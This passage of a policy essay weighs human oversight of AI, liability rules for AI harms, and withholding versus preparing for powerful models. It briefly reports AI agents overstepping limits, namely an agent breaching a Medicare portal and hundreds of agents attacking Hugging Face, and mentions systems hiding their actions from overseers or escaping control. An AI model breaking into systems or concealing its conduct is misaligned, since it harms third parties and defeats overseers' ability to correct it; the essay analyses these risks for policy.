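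In Microsoft's October 2026 study, an AI system diagnosed cases far more accurately than the physicians who might supervise such a system. It decides what to ask a patient, orders tests and revises its possible diagnoses as the results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22 percent for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent (these figures are from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

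An AI that misdiagnoses 17 percent of cases leaves a reviewer many errors to correct. But to improve accuracy, the reviewer would have to be about five times as likely to overturn a wrong diagnosis as a right one, which would be hard for someone who would solve only a third of the cases alone. The study didn't test this, since it compared the AI with individual physicians, not with physicians reviewing its work. It also left out specialist teams and used simulated cases, so it can't show that patients would do better without a doctor's check.

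There is also evidence that people can improve accuracy if the process is different. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases, in which groups that mixed clinicians with AI models did best. The study pooled their separate diagnoses, whereas under a typical oversight rule, one person approves an answer already on the screen. A hospital could copy this by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, though it would lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

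### Why keep the override anyway?

The formula counts every mistake equally, which is reasonable for bird pictures and absurd for missiles. Suppose that an error by the AI costs *H*, and that wrongly overruling it costs *h*. Review then reduces the expected harm if:

ecH > (1 − e)fh

For the AI with a 2 percent error rate, this holds when *H* is more than about eight times *h*. So a reviewer who lowers accuracy by 4.3 points may still be well worth having. If wrongly holding back a command causes an hour's delay and wrongly letting it through blacks out a city, average accuracy should matter little.

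The power to stop a system doesn't require anyone to second-guess its routine outputs, either. A hospital could let a very accurate scan reader work without case-by-case approval and still withdraw it if it began to miss cancers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone can change or halt a single output, from systemic oversight, where people watch many outputs over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight can reveal a gradual decline that no single scan would show, but it is too slow to stop a break-in that takes an hour.

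This gives someone who fears rare, severe failures a good reason to keep the override, but a large *H* doesn't help if the reviewer's *c* is zero. OpenAI presumably could have halted its agent on the morning of the Medicare breach, but it discovered what had happened only when it reviewed old runs. An override is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. AI systems are also becoming harder to monitor as they become more capable, so people may get less warning when they most need it.

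The person who can switch the AI off also has to be able to manage without it. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopy patients before they started using AI. After they had used it routinely, they found growths in 22.4 percent of patients when they worked without it. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that using AI eroded their skill. But if it did, a hospital that relied on AI for ten years might keep the right to switch it off but have nobody ready to take over.

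The two worries therefore lead to different policies for a system that rarely fails. Someone concerned only with accuracy has a reason to remove the routine reviewer, while someone who fears catastrophe has a reason to fund practice that looks wasteful, such as having doctors do some procedures without AI or having grid operators rehearse a shutdown.

It also matters who has the power to stop the system. Article 14 gives that power to people working for whoever uses the system, which makes sense if the danger is a malfunction but offers no protection against a dangerous user, such as an army that turns its autonomous weapons on protesters.

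### The person who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on these mandates in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that promising oversight makes things worse, because it gives agencies an excuse to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can tell critics that a human makes the final decision, without having to show that the algorithm should be used at all.

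Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the use and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and reject it.

His description of human reviewers has held up well. Removing them is not always safer, though, because people facing an automated decision about their benefits or parole may need someone with the authority to hear that their case is unusual, and accuracy scores don't measure whether that need is met. This is a reason to give the official time and real power to change the decision, which many mandates don't do.

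Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, identified a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame for failures they had little control over, which similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

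For example, in 2018 a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, the first pedestrian death of this kind. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and it alerted its operator to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision. Nobody can take control of a car in that time. The operator was supposed to be watching the road throughout and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs intervention, and a company that assigns them this job should expect them to fail. Who should pay when a reviewer misses an error is a separate question for liability law.

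The AI Act risks a similar mismatch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also comes from fatigue, workload and training, which the organization using the system controls. A provider might decide that a line in the manual is enough to meet this duty. The Act separately requires the organization using the system to choose competent, trained overseers and support them, but that requirement doesn't mention automation bias.

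Enforcement would be difficult too. A single bad approval doesn't prove automation bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs such as approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the case. They also worry that a provider that fears a fine might design its product to make reviewers doubt it, and the reviewers would then overturn more correct answers. In the formula, both *c* and *f* would rise, and for an accurate system the rise in *f* matters far more.

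### Testing the reviewer as well as the machine

If oversight sometimes works and sometimes backfires, it makes sense to test it before relying on it. While the AI Act was still a proposal, a contributor to The Parliament Magazine suggested requiring randomized trials of human oversight for each high-risk use. If oversight couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody would be allowed to use the system in that form. The final Act requires effective oversight but not such trials, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define clear standards for "effective."

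A useful trial would measure *e*, *c* and *f* directly by randomly assigning cases to the AI alone, a person alone, and a person reviewing the AI with their usual workload. The catch rate is hard to estimate for good systems because they make few errors. If an AI is wrong in 2 percent of 1,000 cases, the reviewer has only 20 errors to find. Someone who caught six of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. Testers can plant extra errors to get a more precise estimate, but frequent errors keep reviewers alert, so the estimate will probably be too high.

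The power to stop the system needs a different test, such as a drill. It would check whether anyone notices the warning signs, whether they can act without approval from several managers, whether the system reaches a safe state in time, and whether people can carry on without it. A company could run such a drill in an afternoon, and failing it would be very informative. Passing would mean less to someone who fears loss of control, because a drill with a cooperative system doesn't show what would happen with one that was hiding what it was doing.

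Banning every system whose human reviewers fail the test would also go too far. Sánchez describes an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.2 percent of those who had the disease and 90.7 percent of those who didn't, without a specialist checking its results on the spot. If a reviewer made such a system less accurate, the sensible response would be to drop the routine review, audit the results regularly, and keep someone able to shut the system down. An AI that controlled weapons or a power grid should not be used if its reviewers failed the same test.

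## Can liability cover both everyday failures and catastrophes?

Even a well-tested reviewer will miss some of an AI system's mistakes, and liability law determines who pays for the resulting harm. It also gives companies a reason to prevent harm without a regulator having to tell them how. This works well for failures that are common and easy to prove, but badly for the worst catastrophes, because no company can pay out more than it has.

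### Three ways to make a company pay

Under negligence law, a victim must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is responsible in many jurisdictions for anyone it hurts. Product liability falls between the two. The victim must show that a product was defective, for example because of its design or a missing warning, but usually doesn't have to show that the company was careless.

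Suppose a medical chatbot seriously injures 20 users a year and each injury costs $500,000, for a total of $10 million. Twelve of those users have chest pain, and a safeguard costing $3 million a year would prevent their injuries. Since the safeguard costs less than the $6 million of harm it would prevent, a court would probably consider the company careless for leaving it out.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Company's yearly cost without the safeguard | Company's yearly cost with it |
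|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm | $6 million | $3 million |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | $6 million, if leaving out the safeguard counts as a defect | $3 million |
| Strict liability | That the chatbot caused the harm | $10 million | $7 million |

Under all three rules, the company saves money by adding the safeguard. The rules differ over who pays for the other eight injuries, which cost $4 million. Victims bear that cost under negligence, and the company bears it under strict liability. So if the company earned only $2 million a year from the chatbot after paying for the safeguard, strict liability would lead it to withdraw the chatbot. That might be a good result, or it might deprive thousands of patients of useful free advice. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence partly because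 that rule takes better account of benefits to people other than the company.

These incentives depend on victims suing successfully. If only a quarter of them do, the company saves money by leaving out the safeguard under either rule. Under negligence, it would pay $1.5 million without the safeguard and $3 million with it, and under strict liability, $2.5 million without it and $4 million with it.

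### Chatbots in court

An early case shows liability working as intended. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket at full price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him, and that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments, found the airline negligent, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. He had a record of the chatbot's answer and the harm was easy to calculate, so he didn't need an expert on language models.

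Injury cases are harder. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed in 2025. But Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

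By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance", according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, and the standard of reasonable care for a chatbot is still unsettled.

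But they may not need to know exactly how the model works. Anat Lior, another law professor, compares such cases to a self-driving car running a red light, where a court can infer that something was wrong without examining the software. This reasoning works when a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home. It is less helpful when a court must decide how much a vulnerable person's months of conversations with a chatbot contributed to a death.

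Winning a lawsuit also doesn't help the plaintiffs if the company can't pay. Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. In its court filing, the company listed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities" among its reasons (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*). It is trying to sell its business, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license its intellectual property (CBS News, 2026, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Families with unpaid claims may have to share what is left with other creditors. So capability skeptics, too, have a reason to care whether AI companies carry insurance.

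### The trillion-dollar gap

The problem is much worse for a catastrophe. Suppose that a frontier model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If the company can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, the amount it expects to pay is:

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

The company therefore has a financial reason to consider only a twentieth of the harm it risks. A safeguard that would prevent 60 percent of such catastrophes is worth $600 million a year to society. Under strict liability, it saves the company only $30 million a year, so the company wouldn't pay $40 million a year for it. Larger damages awards wouldn't help, because a catastrophe would already bankrupt the company.

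Negligence can do better here. A court would probably blame a catastrophe on the missing safeguard, because the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented it. By adding the safeguard, the company would escape the whole $50 million rather than $30 million of it, so spending $40 million would make sense. But this works only if courts can tell which safeguards were reasonable. And no company would spend more than $50 million a year to escape this liability, even on a safeguard worth ten times as much.

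Smaller catastrophes don't have this problem. The same company could pay in full for a cyberattack that did $10 billion in damage, so strict liability would give it the right incentive. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. These thresholds apply to any 12-month period as well as to single events. A popular chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 100 people in a year might qualify, in which case one rule would cover both everyday failures and catastrophes.

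Strict liability doesn't remove the need to prove causation. Say that a beginner uses a chatbot to make a virus. In the 2025 biology trial, the central estimate was that AI made beginners about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. If that ratio applied here, the chance that this attacker would have failed without AI is:

1 − 1/1.4 ≈ 29%

Civil courts usually ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. The victims would win only if the chatbot had more than doubled the attacker's chances, so they would lose here even though it made the attack considerably more likely. They would also need to find out which model the attacker used.

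Liability is also harder to establish when a criminal uses an AI model to carry out an attack. Courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for what a criminal did with its product, unless the company should have foreseen it. A hardware store, for example, usually isn't liable for a burglary committed with a crowbar it sold. An AI company that has tested whether its model can help with weapons would find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable, which gives it a legal reason not to test.

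Finally, a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to bring a case, or no courts to hear it, and then the company would pay nothing under any of these rules.

### Weil's answer

Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed the best-known way to make liability work for catastrophes. His article on the subject, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. His proposal includes making the developers of advanced AI strictly liable, because he regards training and deploying it as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives.

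Second, he would have courts award punitive damages (damages beyond what it takes to compensate the victim) for risks too large to insure. Since nobody could collect these damages after a catastrophe, courts would award them in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. For example, Hugging Face survived the attack by OpenAI's agents (700 of them, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*) and could sue. Under Weil's proposal, a court could increase the damages based on how much worse the same behavior might have been against a power grid.

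In the example above, the company expects to pay $50 million of a $1 billion expected loss, which leaves $950 million. If the same weakness in its models led to 19 smaller successful lawsuits a year, punitive damages of $50 million in each would make up the difference. The company would then have a reason to fix the weakness before it caused a catastrophe.

A developer could respond to liability by stopping its agents from breaking into companies that are likely to sue, without reducing the agents' general tendency to break into systems. Weil would therefore assign a larger share of the damages to incidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is the right principle, but a judge would find it difficult to apply.

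Third, Weil would make developers carry liability insurance. If the company had to insure itself for $200 billion on top of the $50 billion it could pay, the expected payout would rise from $50 million to $250 million, or a quarter of the expected harm. A fair premium would be about $200 million a year. To assess the risk, the insurer might send in auditors and charge less for a model that did well in their tests. But no insurer could cover the full $1 trillion, and even $200 billion of coverage might be hard to find. The United States has made the owners of nuclear plants carry insurance since 1957, but the same law limits how much the industry must pay after an accident.

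The main difficulty with Weil's punitive damages is that someone has to estimate the risk. A capability skeptic might put the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe at one in 100,000 a year, a hundredth of the figure in the example. The expected harm would then be only $10 million. Weil's formula would therefore move the dispute about AI's future into court, where each side would hire its own experts. Weil's supporters can fairly reply that awarding nothing also relies on an estimate, namely that the risk is zero. A statute could make the awards less arbitrary by having a public body publish the figures courts should use.

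American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. If Hugging Face's losses were $1 million, adding $50 million in punitive damages would far exceed that ratio. A formula announced in advance would give companies fair warning, but it isn't clear that the Court would accept it.

Ramakrishnan makes a more troubling objection to relying on any kind of liability. Fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, although society depends on them to discover those risks. An employee's memo about a dangerous model can help victims show that the company knew of the danger, and punitive damages based on known risks would make such a memo even more costly. Courts could remove the reward for staying ignorant by basing those damages on what a competent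 company would have discovered, but developers would still have reasons to keep their results quiet. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or neutral experts need the power to check models beforehand, and this seems right whichever liability rule a country chooses.

He would also change negligence law. If a model did something that would be a serious crime for a person, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the case could go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Both the Hugging Face attack and a bad enough medical answer could qualify. This is a more modest change than Weil's and would help with both worries, but it wouldn't enable victims to collect damages from a bankrupt company.

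### Who should pay?

A hospital might buy an AI tool that its seller advertises as highly accurate to decide which emergency patients need help first. If the hospital then sends its triage nurse home and a patient dies, a capability skeptic would blame the hospital for relying on a tool it hadn't tested, or the seller for exaggerating what the tool could do. If only the seller had to pay, hospitals would have less reason to test what they buy.

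A criminal might instead use the model underlying the same tool to shut down the hospital's computers. In that case, the hospital hasn't overtrusted anything, and nobody has oversold the model, since it worked superbly. Someone who fears catastrophe would want the developer to pay because it built and released such a powerful model, and because no hospital can make the model safer.

Weil's priorities fit the second case better. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with him, explains that he is less concerned with how products such as AI doctors serve customers than with harm to third parties. This makes economic sense if customers can judge the product, because they can refuse to buy a bad one, while a stranger whose computers an agent attacks has no choice. But skeptics think customers often can't judge it, and that companies exploit this.

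Proposed laws also divide liability differently between developers and deployers (the organizations that put a system to use). The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply product liability to AI. Developers could be liable for defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about their products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Skeptics should want the rule about broken promises. Deployers could be liable if they misused a system or modified it without authorization, but they could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's model law exempts deployers and users entirely, and it voids contracts that force them to cover a frontier developer's costs. These rules are sensible for a catastrophe,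 but applied to medical chatbots they would let a reckless hospital off too easily.

Kahn's article mentions that strict liability may lead AI companies to move into their customers' businesses, a side effect that might bother a skeptic. A developer that must pay for a hospital's mistakes might prefer to offer the medical service itself, where it can control how people use the model. That would leave fewer independent buyers who could notice that the model was no good.

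### Warnings and legal shields

Many AI products tell users to check important answers. A good warning lets people protect themselves, and it would be strange to hold a company responsible for every user who ignored one. But a company can use a warning to shift responsibility for its mistakes onto people who can't detect them. If it advertises an AI doctor on television and tells users in small print to verify everything, most people will believe the advertisement. Automation bias makes this worse, because even trained doctors often accept a machine's wrong answer.

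The AI LEAD Act takes a reasonable position on warnings. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an adequate warning would have to tell ordinary users enough to understand the foreseeable risks. Companies wouldn't have to warn about obvious risks, but the law would presume that risks are not obvious to anyone under 18. A warning such as "This tool missed 20 percent of heart attacks in testing" would probably meet this standard, while "AI can make mistakes" probably wouldn't.

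For a catastrophe, warnings are almost useless. An attacker won't obey a notice that forbids making weapons, and the victims never saw it.

A legal shield does the opposite of a punitive damages rule by protecting companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls liability a "stick" and immunity a "carrot" that can encourage outside audits and openness. According to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a senator introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would offer this immunity to developers whose products professionals use. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of its training data, evaluations, known failures and instructions to the model. According to VentureBeat, it would lose protection if it acted recklessly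 or took more than 30 days to update the documents after changing the model or discovering a flaw. A doctor who misread an AI's treatment plan would remain liable.

Skeptics should welcome the disclosures but dislike the legal protection developers get in return. A developer could truthfully publish that its model fails a fifth of the time and still be protected, while the doctor was liable for errors that no busy person would catch. It would be better to protect only developers whose products meet a tested standard, such as a maximum error rate for a particular use.

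In a $1 trillion catastrophe, by contrast, victims would give up relatively little in this trade, since they could collect at most a twentieth of their losses anyway. Early disclosure might also prevent the disaster. But a liability shield would block the smaller lawsuits that Weil relies on. Safety standards also go out of date as models improve, so a company could meet last year's standard with a model that last year's tests weren't designed to examine. A government could protect companies from punitive damages when they pass current independent tests, while still making them compensate people they hurt.

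### Models that anyone can download

Liability is especially awkward for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't watch how people use them, cut off an attacker or fix a flaw in copies people already have. It may also earn nothing from most users, so it can't charge them for the risk.

The Future of Life Institute's model law would make a frontier developer that releases a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, including harm from versions modified by others. If the yearly risk of such harm is 0.1 percent, a company that can pay $50 billion would expect to pay about $250 million over the five years and might keep the model closed instead. A company worth $10 million would expect to pay about $50,000, so the threat would barely affect it. The law would therefore most strongly deter the richest developers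 rather than the most dangerous releases, and a developer beyond the reach of American courts could ignore it. The law limits the burden by covering only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few small developers can afford.

Someone who fears catastrophe may welcome fewer open releases. A capability skeptic has a reason to regret having fewer, since outside researchers can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. For everyday failures, it usually makes more sense to hold responsible the company that turns an open model into a product than the model's publisher. A hospital supplier that builds a triage tool on a free model can test the tool and set its price, which the publisher can't do.

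### The law in December 2026

The European Union is close to this position. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt its revised Product Liability Directive, which makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. It applies to products put on the market after that date. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product can be liable if a defect in that software causes damage.

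This should help a patient injured by a medical chatbot. It wouldn't help Moffatt, whose loss was purely financial, or a job applicant treated unfairly by a hiring tool. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it either. It also wouldn't cover an agent that its developer uses only internally, because that agent isn't on the market.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps by making negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after the member states and the European Parliament failed to agree. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses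 the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and notes that the debate now includes harm that systems cause during testing.

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so most victims have to rely on state law. In October, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from December 2, would create federal safety rules for frontier models and go further on liability. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026), it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

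That clause fits the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach well. A skeptic can support it because it makes companies pay for unreliable agents, and someone who fears catastrophe can support it because it makes them pay for losing control. But a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice is a user, not a third party. The clause may also miss the worst kind of misuse, since a model that helps a terrorist make a virus is doing what its user intended. A separate bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

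Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage, but states could act sooner. The bill's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), so a state could still protect the patient as well as the third party.

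## Should powerful models be withheld, or should society prepare for them?

Liability can't stop an attacker who already has the model, and it comes too late for anyone a catastrophe kills. Many people who fear catastrophe therefore want to limit access to dangerous capabilities from the start. This strategy is called nonproliferation, after efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The alternative is resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. To protect hospitals from a model that is good at hacking, a nonproliferation policy would limit who can get the model, while a resilience policy would fix security flaws in the hospitals' computers.

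A government can do some of both. But capability skepticism and catastrophic risk concern conflict more sharply here than over audits or liability, because Narayanan and Kapoor think the obvious ways to keep AI in few hands would make society more fragile.

### The case for withholding

The first step in the argument is that only a few companies need regulating. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A government can inspect five companies, but not every server a hacker might attack. Few companies make the chips that train frontier models, so a government can also slow developers in a rival country through export controls, which limit what companies may send abroad.

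Nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. A government that wrongly allows the release of a dangerous model's weights therefore can't undo the mistake, whereas wrongly withholding a harmless model for six months deprives people of six months of its benefits.

The third step is that delay helps defenders more than attackers. A hacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a defender has to find the weakness, write and test a fix, and get thousands of organizations to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers have this advantage in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that their argument that AI will change the economy slowly doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

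Their essay is a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI's economic effects have so far been normal but thinks its dangers are not. Thompson points out that new models have abilities that even their developers didn't expect, which he thinks justifies rules against companies selling products that are too dangerous. Such surprises are a strong reason to test models before release but a weaker reason to withhold any particular model, since an unexpected ability might help defenders as much as attackers.

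People who fear that AI will escape human control have a further reason to keep it in few hands, because a government can watch a handful of developers. Resilience offers less protection against this risk. Better-secured servers would help against an agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, but they might not help much against a system that was better at hacking than every defender.

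### The case for preparing

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation mainly because it relies on a single barrier. Suppose an access limit keeps a hacking model from nine criminals in ten, and a hospital has four defenses, each of which stops half of the attacks that reach it. One attack in 16 then succeeds. If one defense fails, one in 8 succeeds, and the risk to that hospital doubles. But if someone steals the model's weights and publishes them, ten times as many criminals have the model, and the risk rises tenfold at every hospital. A country that had relied on the access limit and neglected its hospitals' defenses would have little else to stop the attacks.

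Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions concentrate power. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare a market with few AI models to computing in the 2000s, when worms could spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If thousands of products use the same model, one weakness exposes them all. Moreover, only employees have the deep access that safety research needs, so few people can do that research if only a few companies may build the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about AI escaping, so they see exclusive control by a small group as a danger in itself.

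Their third argument is that copies of a powerful model appear within months. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI needs no similarly scarce ingredient, since the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. A rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to help AI companies share information about such attempts, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). To stop copying, a government would have to restrict open-weight models first, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually where researchers may work.

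Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose many mundane improvements to society's defenses. They would use AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids, and extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find where the safeguards fail. Most of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

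The biological measures also restrict access, but to materials rather than models. They are promising because an attacker needs physical materials to make a virus. So Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to restrictions that people can get around, and they would presumably view AI nonproliferation more favorably if building powerful models required a material as hard to obtain as uranium.

They find encouragement in history. Automated tools have long been far better than people at detecting software flaws, and although these tools were freely available, they mostly helped defenders, who had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But the comparison omits that a skilled person still had to turn each flaw the tools found into an attack. Many badly defended places have been safe partly because few people had that skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026)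 reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability. It found an unclear practical gain in the model's ability to find flaws, but a real jump in its ability to *exploit* them, about seven months ahead of the trend.

### Which restrictions are extraordinary?

Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction. They object to "extraordinary" interventions, which they identify by three marks:

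- The intervention is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that someone anticipates rather than harm that has happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

These are matters of degree, and an intervention doesn't need all three marks to count. The more of them it has, the stronger its justification should be, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists.

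By this standard, they consider some restrictions modest. They accept that voluntary tests before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They consider export controls on chips modest and open to reasonable disagreement, although they doubt that the controls stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They even accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. So they disagree with supporters of nonproliferation mainly about how long a restriction can last and how much a government should rely on it.

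### Claude Mythos, from April to June

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. This used nonproliferation to support resilience, and because Anthropic acted voluntarily, no government had to use extraordinary powers. The announcement also had a large political effect. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to it, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns.

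Glasswing shows that a developer can hold back a valuable model and let defenders use it first. It's unclear whether the delay prevented any attacks, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model immediately. The organizations given early access were also not the ones most at risk. Kapoor and Narayanan call the program important but insufficient, since a small hospital or a school district has nobody to run such a model and fix the problems it finds.

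The head start was also short. On June 9, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore ended part of the restriction itself, before any competitor's copy could.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Officials feared that the models could end up with foreign military intelligence services. But according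 to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release only days earlier.

The letter had all three marks: it was precautionary, its burden fell on Anthropic and its customers rather than on any spy, and it bypassed much of the normal process. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes it as a secret letter, sent without warning, that in effect withdrew a technology globally. The essay adds that the law hasn't settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

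On June 26 the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of access had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. On the same day, OpenAI released its newest model to a short list of government-approved partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes this as the start of a new regime of government control over frontier releases. Commerce later withdrew the June 12 controls entirely, saying it had reassessed the risk of diversion (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

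These events are good evidence that a government can withdraw a model very quickly if one company runs it on its own servers. They also show that a poorly targeted restriction takes tools away from defenders. It is unknown whether the letter kept anything from a foreign intelligence service, and the same letter would have achieved nothing if Anthropic had already published the weights.

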